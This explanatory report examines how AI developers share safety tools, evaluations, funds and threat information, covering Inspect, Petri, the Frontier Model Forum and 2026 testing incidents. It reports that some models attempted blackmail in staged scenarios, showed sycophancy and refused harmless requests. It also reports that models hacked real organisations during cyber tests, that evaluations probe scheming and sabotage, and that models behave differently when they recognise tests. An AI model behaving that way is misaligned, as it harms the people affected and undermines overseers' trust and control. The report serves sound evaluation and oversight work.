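# Shared safety resources among AI developers: how much they are used, and why

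## What developers can pool, and how use is measured

A shared safety resource, or pool, is a tool, an evaluation, a body of information, a fund or a supply of computing power that several organisations may use to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Companies that develop AI could each build all of this alone, and largely do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks better sharing of information about incidents and attacks second in importance on its list, and describes the lessons as "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts secure infrastructure for outside testing and shared reporting of incidents among the needs that cut across all its research areas. It is hard to establish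 how much the existing pools are used, because the answer depends on what a pool holds and what one counts as use.

Four kinds of organisation build, fund or use these pools. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models and compete to sell them. Industry forums bring these competitors together to work on safety. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director (Meserole, 2026). Government testing institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), evaluate models for the state and publish some of their methods. Independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, also test models but are not part of the companies or governments.

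### Five kinds of pool

Tools are the clearest example of what developers can pool. In May 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, free software for setting up, running, scoring and logging tests of AI models. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, METR and several government bodies now run their own evaluations on it.

Evaluations are the tests themselves, made up of questions, tasks and scoring rules. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 of them ready to run on any model, in areas such as coding, reasoning and behaviour. Companies can also share evaluations with each other without publishing them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats this exercise as a first step towards deeper cooperation.

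Developers can pool information about threats and weaknesses. For example, a company that discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, can warn the others before attackers try it on them. *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum to share such vulnerabilities, along with threats and dangerous capabilities.

Developers can pool money in a common fund. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025, pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Governments, companies and charities have put £27 million into it, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

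The last of the five shared resources is computing power. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gives safety researchers free use of a cluster of specialised processors (256 in 2025), because many researchers outside industry cannot afford to work with large models.

Felstead's longer list of what companies could do together includes common technical standards and agreements to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Those are promises about conduct, which companies keep or break rather than use as a shared resource, so the question of low use hardly arises.

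### Rival and non-rival resources

Economists call computing time and money rival resources because what one researcher uses is unavailable to others. Software is non-rival, so any number of evaluators can run a program such as Inspect without taking anything from each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) groups computing and software together as "AI safety infrastructure" because both support research from outside the AI system under study. Measuring use requires separating them, since low use of computing means something different from low use of software.

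Shared computing processors have a fixed capacity that has already been paid for, and idle hours can't be stored for later. Low use is therefore visible waste, which a manager can express as a percentage. Insomnia, one of Columbia University's shared research clusters, averaged 91% daily utilisation between July 2025 and March 2026, according to Columbia SRCPAC's *Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026).

When a resource is almost fully used, however, the percentage in use no longer tracks demand. Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia's Growing Need for Supercomputing Power* reports that researchers applying to one national scheme asked for more than 2.2 billion computing hours in a year, nearly three times what the scheme had to give. A machine would be full whether demand equalled supply or was three times as large. Similarly, the Alignment Project received over 800 applications in its first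 round and made 60 grants. The number of grants reflects the budget and the selection, and doesn't show how many researchers wanted one.

Heavy use of a rival resource also leaves less for other users. CAIS limits jobs on its cluster to 48 hours unless staff approve a longer one, moves jobs that need many processors down the queue, and warns that reserving processors before conference deadlines may be impossible. Admission rules also reduce the number of users, since CAIS has restricted new outside applications to researchers who hold a safety grant from one funder, Schmidt Sciences.

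Software has no capacity limit, so its use can't be measured as a percentage of capacity. An extra user barely affects the others, but has to fit the shared tool into existing systems and routines. Whenever the benefit outweighs that work, adoption helps the user and harms nobody. Low use means that developers duplicate work or that nobody runs some of the tests. Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that information is underused to the extent that the firm that discovered it captures its economic value. A fee or a refusal to share excludes people who could have been served at no extra cost.

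Test sets fit this description imperfectly. Running a test does not use it up, but if its questions end up in developers' training data, scores rise without any change in the ability the test was meant to measure, a problem that Bucknall and colleagues also raise. The people who maintain a test may therefore have good reason to withhold it from most of those who could run it. Reports of weaknesses are also risky to share, because a working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Although such a report is non-rival and free to copy, the company that shares it bears an exposure cost, meaning the expected loss from revealing trade secrets, weak points, or grounds for a lawsuit or a bad headline.

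### Membership, contribution and take-up

Joining a pool, contributing to it and using what it holds are separate acts. Contribution means the data, code, money, staff time or access to models that a member supplies. Take-up means use of the pool's contents.

Public documents mostly record membership and contribution. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' published safety policies, gave the developer Cohere a quarter of the available credit for sharing information with peers and governments. The supporting quotations name industry bodies for which Cohere helps write guidance, including one it co-founded, and mention that it submits its public models to outside benchmarks. These quotations are evidence of membership and contribution, but they don't show how often Cohere's engineers consult anything those bodies produce.

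*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) applied a stricter test and did not give Stability AI the point for information sharing, on the ground that its partnerships with other companies were not primarily about safety. But scoring from the outside can miss private sharing. Some entries in that study read "No relevant evidence found", and a company that shares in private would get the same entry as one that shares nothing.

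Some pools are designed so that the contributors and the users are different people. OpenAI pays into the Alignment Project, and researchers elsewhere spend the money. OpenAI itself uses the pool only if its staff later read the results and act on them. Many organisations do the reverse with Inspect, using the software without contributing code. Whether this counts as free-riding (benefiting from a pool while leaving others to contribute) matters less for Inspect, which AISI would maintain anyway, than for a pool that depends on its members' reports.

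### What each measure counts

Suppose that ten companies run a shared library of jailbreaks. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Result for one year |
|---|---|
| Members | 10 |
| Members that logged in at least once | 8 |
| Members that tested their own models with the library | 2 |
| Items contributed | 1,200 |
| Share from the largest contributor | 90% (1,080 items) |
| Decisions changed | 1 |

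A press release could truthfully report that the library has ten members and 1,200 items, added at about a hundred a month, even though one company filled the library and eight of the ten members never ran a test with it.

Membership counts are the easiest measure to obtain and the least informative, since members don't have to do anything after joining. User lists also tend to include people who have stopped using a service. Columbia's count for a data-transfer service was 335 in August 2025, when staff removed inactive users, and 370 by April 2026. If staff hadn't removed them, the April count would have been higher without any more people using the service.

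The number of active users is a better guide, but it depends on how activity is defined. The invented library has either eight active users or two. Columbia's computing records show the same problem in a real case. Over 180 days, the free and educational tier of the Insomnia cluster completed 883,799 jobs, more than any department, but it ranked seventh by hours of running time, with 82,084. Its average job lasted under six minutes, compared with about 52 for the physics department. Columbia SRCPAC regards hours as the more accurate reflection of consumption, which is surely right for dividing up a scarce machine, but neither figure measures how many students learned to use the cluster.

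Counting contributed items or contributors gives a trivial correction the same weight as a warning that stops an attack. The count also depends on the pool's rules. Inspect had over 50 contributors in 2024, according to UK AISI, and has since passed 240, which suggests a growing community. But its companion collection, Inspect Evals, now accepts code only from contributors its maintainers have approved in advance, as Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* explains. Others can report faults or list an evaluation in a register. The number of contributors to Inspect Evals could therefore fall while use of the collection rises.

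The largest contributor's share is meant to measure how much a pool depends on one member. A pool that gets 90% of its contents from one company is fragile, and the other members may be holding back. But a government institute that writes a tool and gives it away also supplies nearly all of it, and that tool may be widely used. The share can also fall because the pool has lost material. If the dominant company in the invented library stops reporting, the largest contributor's share probably drops, but only 120 items remain.

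Changed decisions are the measure closest to a pool's purpose, such as when a company repairs a filter, delays a release or drops a method because of something it found there. They are also the hardest to observe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* states that shared information has supported members' efforts to make their models safer and more secure. This claim concerns the effect of sharing on companies' work, but it comes from the body that runs the exchange, and outsiders cannot tell what the companies would have done without it. The measure also misses cases where a company runs a shared test, finds nothing wrong and releases its model as planned, even though the test gave it better grounds for that decision.

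### Non-use and underuse

A pool is underused when more use would benefit its members jointly by more than it would cost, so an unused pool is not necessarily underused. Adopting a shared tool would bring a developer a benefit *b* and the other members a benefit *e* (such as bug reports and results they can compare with their own), at a cost *c*. The developer's non-use is underuse only if *b* + *e* is greater than *c*.

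Suppose switching to a shared tool takes six weeks of an engineer's time (*c*), saves the developer four weeks (*b*) and saves other developers three. A developer that considers only its own time won't switch, even though switching would save a week overall. If the others would save only one week, not switching is the right choice. Underuse can also occur when *b* alone exceeds *c*, for instance because nobody at the company knows of the tool or because of stigma, the fear that using it signals weakness. For a rival resource, *c* must include whatever the next person in the queue loses, so a full cluster may be running jobs that are less valuable than those waiting.

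A developer's own tool may be better for its purposes. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, spent about a year on its own framework and ran tens of thousands of test samples on it before changing to Inspect. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the drawbacks of changing: less control over design, a looser fit with its needs, a longer wait for new features, and perhaps weeks of work to move existing tests across. In favour of changing, Apollo had had trouble converting its tests for partners who used other software, and Inspect offered features that Apollo would have needed months to build. It decided to change after a three-month trial, and expected the benefits to outweigh the effort. This was one organisation's forecast, but it illustrates what *b* and *c* consist of, and why an outsider who saw only that Apollo was not yet using Inspect could not have called that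 a mistake.

Emergency reserves, by contrast, are valuable even when idle. Incident response, as the Frontier Model Forum defines it, begins only once somebody has identified an incident, so an agreement between developers to lend each other specialists or computing during an attack might go unused for years. If there were a 5% chance each year of needing it, and it would then prevent £100 million of damage, it would be worth an average of £5 million a year. Drills would be a fairer test of such a reserve than usage figures, since they at least show how quickly help arrives.

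Low use of one tool may also mean that developers have chosen another. Open-source safety tools have multiplied so much that developers can find them hard to navigate, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025). Developers might have passed over a tool for a better one, which leaves nobody worse off, or the people who needed it might never have come across it. Download figures would be equally low in both cases, so one would have to find out what the non-users do instead to tell which it was.

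## Information sharing and joint testing between AI companies

Most of the direct sharing of safety resources that AI companies have disclosed takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. Outside the Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and several developers have hired the same testing contractor. Public documents give a fair picture of who belongs to these arrangements and of some of the money involved, but they contain much less about what companies did with the information they received.

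### The Forum and its fund

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a company that wants to join must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, that it has a track record of safety, and that it has "clear intentions to contribute". The report does not specify how much a member must contribute, so membership alone is weak evidence of how much a company does contribute. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which would pay for a small staff to convene the members' own experts.

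The members also pool money in the AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies and four philanthropic donors set up in late 2023 as a $12 million initiative to support safety research and independent evaluations. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, which opened in April 2024, and more than $5.2 million to another 11 in November 2025. The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, roughly three-quarters of the total, but the executive director's letter in the annual report puts the sum allocated at more than $10 million. The larger figure may include grants that the Forum made directly. The report doesn't break the $12 million down by donor, so outsiders can't tell how much came from the competing companies.

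The long gap between the rounds may be partly due to a change of manager. The Meridian Institute, which ran the fund at first, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. Even so, the fund has given out most of its money.

One grantee, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions to measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain it. The annual report does not state how many companies run the test or give an example of a release that its results affected. Another grantee wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but at the time of the annual report they still awaited a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

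### The information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum reached a formal agreement on sharing information twenty months after its founding. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025) describes a year of work with members' experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover and what legal protection the companies needed. Before the agreement, the Forum helped alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had found. This carried little risk, since the publishing company had already chosen to reveal the material.

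All the members signed the agreement, which is voluntary and covers three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the data from which a model learns).
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who might make them.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or a high degree of autonomy.

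The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. It defines information sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions, meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a notice that a company sends to an authority after an event crosses a set threshold, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing an event and recovering from it.

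The distinction affects how much companies are willing to share. If telling the Forum about a problem created a duty to report it to a regulator, a cautious company would tell the Forum less. Nobody would then hear about near-misses, which fall below the threshold for formal reports. The Forum therefore recommends keeping information sharing separate from reporting to regulators. It also limits what recipients may do with a rival's information to nine uses, all tied to safety or security, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. These limits should make sharing less risky, but the Forum hasn't published how it checks compliance.

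It is harder to establish how much sharing has followed. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including whole repositories of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The May brief says that sharing had led to concrete improvements across member companies, but gives no examples. The table shows what outsiders can and can't learn from these documents.

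| Figure | Published? |
|---|---|
| Companies that signed | Yes: all six members |
| Grants from the AI Safety Fund | Yes: 23, worth about $9.2 million |
| Items shared under the agreement | No |
| Each member's share of those items | No |
| Members that tested their own models with a shared item | No |
| Time between finding a flaw and warning the others | No |
| Decisions changed | Claimed in general terms, with no count or example |

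The Forum has good reason to withhold some of this. A count by company could embarrass whichever member reported the most flaws, and that member might then report fewer. A yearly total for the whole group, or the typical delay between finding a flaw and warning others about it, would not single out any company. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the Forum's exchange is used heavily every day or as little as the hypothetical library of jailbreaks described earlier.

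A simple count of items would also have been hard to interpret, because the companies had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. The Forum has since released one, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The framework combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could deploy it and how easily someone could discover it. It covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they do, it could report how many serious warnings it passed on in a year without revealing their content or source.

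### Scores on the White House commitments

Other researchers have tried to measure sharing from the companies' own publications. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to work towards sharing information on risks with other companies and with governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. They accepted evidence only from the companies' own public documents, dated no later than 31 December 2024.

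Four of the indicators concern information sharing. All 16 companies got credit for belonging to some forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Nine got credit for sharing non-public information with other companies, and seven for belonging to a forum that exchanges information on risks, in most cases because they were members of the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with government, since both had agreed to give the US institute access to their models. The companies averaged 53% across the four indicators. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 100%, the other four Frontier Model Forum members 75%, and the remaining ten companies either 25% or 50%.

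The share of companies receiving credit thus fell from 100% to 12.5% as the indicators required more than belonging to a group, which fits the distinction between membership and contribution. But the scores can't show whether the Forum's agreement increased sharing, because the evidence ends three months before the members signed it. Besides, all six members already had the maximum score for sharing with other companies and for belonging to a forum that exchanges information on risks, so the agreement couldn't have raised those scores however much it increased sharing. None of the four indicators measures take-up.

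Forum members also did better across all eight commitments in the same study, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other companies. This is weak evidence that the Forum changes behaviour, because its members are among the largest developers, they include most of the companies that signed the commitments first, and membership itself earned them credit on information sharing.

### Sharing about copied models

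What the members exchange is rarely made public, but reports in April 2026 described one example. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, often at a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. It is adversarial when a developer does this with a competitor's model in breach of the terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

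All three companies have a commercial interest in sharing warnings about copying, because they stand to lose customers to cheaper imitations. One person familiar with the findings told reporters that US officials estimate copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. A warning about a suspicious user helps a rival against a common competitor and does the sender little harm. Companies have less reason to send a warning about a jailbreak, because it exposes the sender more and may help a rival to improve. In the terms used earlier, a company that joins an exchange on copying can expect a large private benefit *b*, so its decision depends less on how much it values the benefit *e* to the others.

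Members do not necessarily share more about copying than about jailbreaks. Warnings about jailbreaks may be more frequent but attract less attention, since no company gains from publicity about them. The companies did have a reason to publicize their cooperation on copying. OpenAI had sent Congress a memo in February accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying, and people familiar with the exchange said that the companies wanted clearer guidance from the government. The same people said that sharing about copying was still limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust rules allowed.

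Copying also fits poorly within the agreement's published terms, which restrict shared information to safety and security uses, because lost revenue is not a safety or security concern. The companies argue that copying does affect safety because copied models often lack the safeguards of the originals. It isn't public whether they share information about copying under the March 2025 agreement or a separate arrangement.

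### The exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI (2025) reported its tests of the same two Claude models.

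Each company tested the other's models through the public API, the interface paying customers use to connect their software to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that would otherwise have blocked the tests, but each still had less access than a developer has to its own models. Anthropic had to leave out evaluations that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. It also omitted OpenAI's o3-pro because it didn't work with the interface Anthropic's tools best supported.

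Anthropic's largest test used one AI model to play users in simulated conversations and another to score the results. The main scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns, and Anthropic also ran 250 longer ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models or o3 to help with plainly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of these deliberately extreme conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate set of staged scenarios, which Anthropic had to modify for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 attempted blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

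OpenAI's tests covered obedience to instructions, resistance to jailbreaks, factual accuracy and scheming (pursuing a goal by deception). Some of the main results were:

- In one test of whether a model would reveal a hidden password, both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores.
- On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the time. They therefore made few false statements, but in a test on biographical facts o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, along with more errors.
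- On jailbreaks the Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff checked one of these tests by hand and put most of the gap down to mistakes by the automatic grader.
- Across 13 scheming scenarios, each run 100 times, the two companies' models showed almost no overall difference.

The exercise also shows that a test written inside one company carries assumptions about that company's models, which someone has to find and remove before the scores mean the same thing for other models. Anthropic had built its main testing software around Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of the conversations. Bowman and colleagues were almost certain that their own set-up was the cause. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller models. Because of these problems, both companies warned readers against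 exact comparisons.

OpenAI found the joint tests straightforward to run and thought common testing software would make later rounds easier. Bowman and colleagues thought such close coordination took a lot of organising, and they expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They preferred to publish test materials for anyone to use. More than a year later, neither company seems to have published results from a second round.

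Relations between the companies were also poor at the time. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in August, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. The dispute may have discouraged a repeat of the joint exercise, but Anthropic's stated reason is enough to explain its own reluctance. If published tests give other developers most of the same benefit with far less coordination, running the exercise only once is not clearly underuse.

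The benefits of the first round are also uncertain. Anthropic said OpenAI's tests had shown it limitations in its own models. OpenAI said the results generally matched its existing research priorities, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched before the results came out. Confirmation from a competitor is useful, particularly where a company might judge itself too leniently, but the evidence of the tests' value would be stronger if they had found a fault that OpenAI had missed and then fixed.

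### Whether warnings travelled in 2026

A series of accidents in 2026 can be used to check how well AI companies warn each other. During cybersecurity tests, models from several developers acted against real organisations when they should have been confined to fictional targets. The first public case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, published in August. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

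After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). All three incidents happened in tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, an outside testing company. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covers two further disclosures, one by OpenAI about another test with Irregular and one by UK AISI about its own tests. Meta followed with a disclosure two days later, according to The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026).

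| Developer | Outside tester | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | None reported | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role the following week |
| Anthropic (three organisations) | Irregular | From April | 30 July |
| OpenAI (one website) | Irregular | July, exact day not published | 4 August |
| Anthropic and OpenAI (19 actions) | UK AISI | July | 4 August |
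| Meta (one organisation) | Irregular | Not published | 6 August |

Unlike in the other cases, UK AISI's researchers had deliberately given the models internet access. They counted 19 actions aimed at real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so the count overstates the number of separate problems. AISI found no resulting harm and no escape from its test environment, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

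For most of the period, Anthropic had no warning to share because it did not know about the incidents. The earliest happened in April, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the affected companies discovered them until the last week of July. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* adds that two of the three organisations told Anthropic they had not detected the activity. Up to three months of delay therefore came from a failure to examine test records, and more active information sharing between companies would not by itself have shortened it.

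OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident within days of learning of it. Anthropic said that this disclosure had prompted its own review, and it notified Irregular and the affected companies on 27 July, about a week after OpenAI had identified its own agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all signed the Forum's agreement sixteen months earlier. The public accounts do not establish whether OpenAI also used that channel, or whether Anthropic received a private message before the public disclosure. Because the disclosure came so soon, a private warning could have gained the other companies only a little time.

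The agreement also probably doesn't cover this kind of problem. Its three categories are flaws in models, attacks on models and dangerous abilities of models. An internet connection left open in a test environment is a fault in the testing setup, which doesn't clearly belong to any of them. A company could have used the third category to report what the accident revealed about its model's hacking ability, but a warning to check whether tests were connected to the internet would have been more useful in April. The Forum's May brief recommends voluntary sharing of near-misses like this, but the published categories don't mention them.

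The public record has several other gaps. Anthropic hasn't named the organisations its models reached. Accounts of its review also differ: Axios reported three compromised organisations, while The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes two breaches and a third case in which the model did not pursue an attack. The New York Times also found few details of Meta's incident. AISI doesn't yet know when or to what extent the models recognised that their actions were real.

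### Dependence on one contractor

Irregular ran the test environments in the cases that Anthropic and Meta disclosed and in OpenAI's case of 4 August. The Next Web also connects Irregular with the Hugging Face intrusion, but ComplexDiscovery treats OpenAI's third-party test as separate from that intrusion, and the other accounts support that reading. A contractor that serves several competitors is in a sense a shared safety resource, although its clients buy the service separately and never agreed to pool anything. Irregular, a young company, raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million.

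The accounts of what went wrong don't fully agree. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access, which its instructions had told the models they did not have. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the access was meant to make the tests more realistic, and that the companies had not agreed on the exact procedures and safeguards. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quoted a statement from Irregular denying that there had been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". In all of these versions, the developers and Irregular had different ideas of how the tests would run. A written procedure common to all of Irregular's clients might have revealed the difference.

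The Next Web argues that the real danger is the concentration of testing in one company. Concentration can make errors less likely overall but more likely to affect every developer at once, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose four developers each run their own tests, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of a serious containment error. The chance that at least one has an error in a given year is about 18.5%, and the chance that all four do is about 1 in 160,000. Now suppose all four instead hire one specialist, which is more careful and has a 2% chance per year of an error that affects every client. The chance of any error falls to 2% and the expected number of affected developers falls from 0.2 to 0.08, but the chance that all four are affected together rises to 1 in 50.

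Sharing a competent tester can therefore reduce the number of accidents but make simultaneous failures far more likely. Simultaneous failures do extra damage because they are harder to notice. If every developer's tests contain the same fault, no developer's results look unusual beside the others'. The Hugging Face intrusion, in which Irregular had no reported part, prompted Anthropic's review in 2026. If Irregular had also run all of OpenAI's tests, that outside signal might have come later.

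A shared contractor can also spread a correction quickly, since it sees the records of all its clients. OpenAI's case with Irregular became public eight days after Anthropic had notified the contractor, and Meta's became public two days later. This timing is consistent with Irregular rechecking its other clients' tests, but also with OpenAI and Meta each starting their own reviews after the news about Hugging Face. The companies haven't published enough to tell which happened.

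Since then, the organizations have mostly acted separately. Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new containment process, Anthropic halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet, and UK AISI began building network controls and live monitoring. OpenAI and Irregular also said they were preparing a white paper on how to contain models during tests. If other developers adopt it, they would share the lesson without having to hire the same company. Using a second contractor for some tests would address the remaining risk of a shared fault, but would mean paying for some of the work twice.

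## Use of open safety tools, common evaluations and shared computing

The use of free software is easier to track than private exchanges between companies, because anyone can look up who has contributed code, how often the software has been downloaded and which papers report using it. Government testers, independent evaluators and researchers all use Inspect and Petri, the two safety tools with the fullest records, which doesn't fit a general claim of low use. It is harder to establish whether the largest developers run these tools on their own models.

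### Inspect

AISI's *Inspect*, the documentation for the UK institute's evaluation software, explains how a test runs with an example about whether a model can work out what other people believe. A dataset supplies questions and correct answers. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. A chain of "solvers" then produces the answer: one asks the model to reason step by step, another collects its reply, and another has it criticise and revise that reply. A "scorer" compares the reply with the correct answer, using a model in this example because replies vary in wording. Inspect logs every sample, so a researcher can check whether a low score was due to the model or to a faulty question.

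A simple test like this is easy to move between models. The user changes the model's name in a one-line command and supplies an access key, and the same script runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Mistral, or on a model the user hosts, such as Meta's Llama. Tests of agents (models that take actions with software tools) need much more preparation. Someone has to build a sandbox (an isolated environment where the model can act without reaching real systems), decide which actions need approval, and find enough computing power for long tasks.

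In June 2026 UK AISI released an Engineering Playbook about the rest of this work. It has five layers: writing tests, isolating them, connecting to model providers while controlling costs, giving researchers a place to work, and hosting the largest downloadable models on a supercomputer. UK AISI says every team that attempts serious evaluation has been building much of this from scratch. If so, installing Inspect is a small part of the integration work. A new evaluator gains a lot from adopting Inspect, while a large developer with its own working system gains less and has more to rebuild.

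That would explain why the clearest adopters are evaluators. METR has built its own open-source platform on top of Inspect for running tests in the cloud. It also contributes to Inspect's code and calls the software "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Apollo Research has retired its old framework and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. Both organisations depend on the tool for their daily work, which is better evidence of use than anything public about the Frontier Model Forum's exchange. However, UK AISI chose these examples for its own announcement, which doesn't mention anyone who tried Inspect and stopped using it.

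Several organisations have also written extensions to Inspect. UK AISI lists 20, of which six are its own and seven come from Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. The other seven come from Anthropic, Hugging Face, the chip company Groq, three smaller organisations and one individual. Outsiders contribute, but two closely connected organisations supplied 13 of the 20, and the software would probably suffer if either lost its funding.

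The companion collection, Inspect Evals, has over 1,000 evaluations according to the same list, but more than 200 according to UK AISI's June announcement. The larger figure may include tests that other people have only listed in the collection's register. Neither figure measures how much the evaluations are used.

Download counts include automated traffic, so they do not show how many people use a tool. In mid-2026, pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* page listed 3,685,829 downloads in 30 days and about 115.5 million in total. Many software teams have servers that reinstall every component each time a programmer changes the code, and each reinstallation can count as a download. A team whose servers did this 500 times a day would produce 15,000 downloads in 30 days, and about 246 such teams would account for all the downloads in that period.

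The page's other numbers also suggest that machines do most of the downloading. Downloads across all versions totaled nearly 24 million over the last quarter. That averages about 8 million a month, more than twice the latest 30-day figure. A few automated systems probably changed their settings, since it is unlikely that half of Inspect's users left within weeks. The most downloaded version had only 6.2% of the quarter's total, which is also consistent with servers repeatedly reinstalling whatever old version a project specifies. The downloads show that Inspect hasn't been abandoned, but not whether it has 500 regular users or 50,000.

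### Petri

Petri automates tests of how a model behaves in long, complicated situations. A researcher writes a "seed", a short instruction about the kind of scenario to create. An AI model called the auditor then fills in the details by writing the users' messages, defining the software tools available to the model under test, and inventing what those tools return. After many turns, another model acts as judge and scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. According to The Decoder, Petri is based on Inspect.

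Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and reports using it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first outside user, UK AISI, tested Sonnet 4.5 with a pre-release version, according to Anthropic. UK AISI later based its tests of whether models would sabotage safety research on Petri. Anthropic had built Petri on Inspect, which UK AISI wrote, so these two organisations, at least, have used each other's tools.

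The institute had to adapt Petri. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe simulated scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so they tried to make the scenarios resemble real work. When Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from their version with transcripts from the basic one, it judged theirs less test-like 74% of the time. On ordinary tasks, models could hardly tell the simulated transcripts from records of the institute's real use of Claude. When prompted, however, both models tested could still distinguish the sabotage tests from real use.

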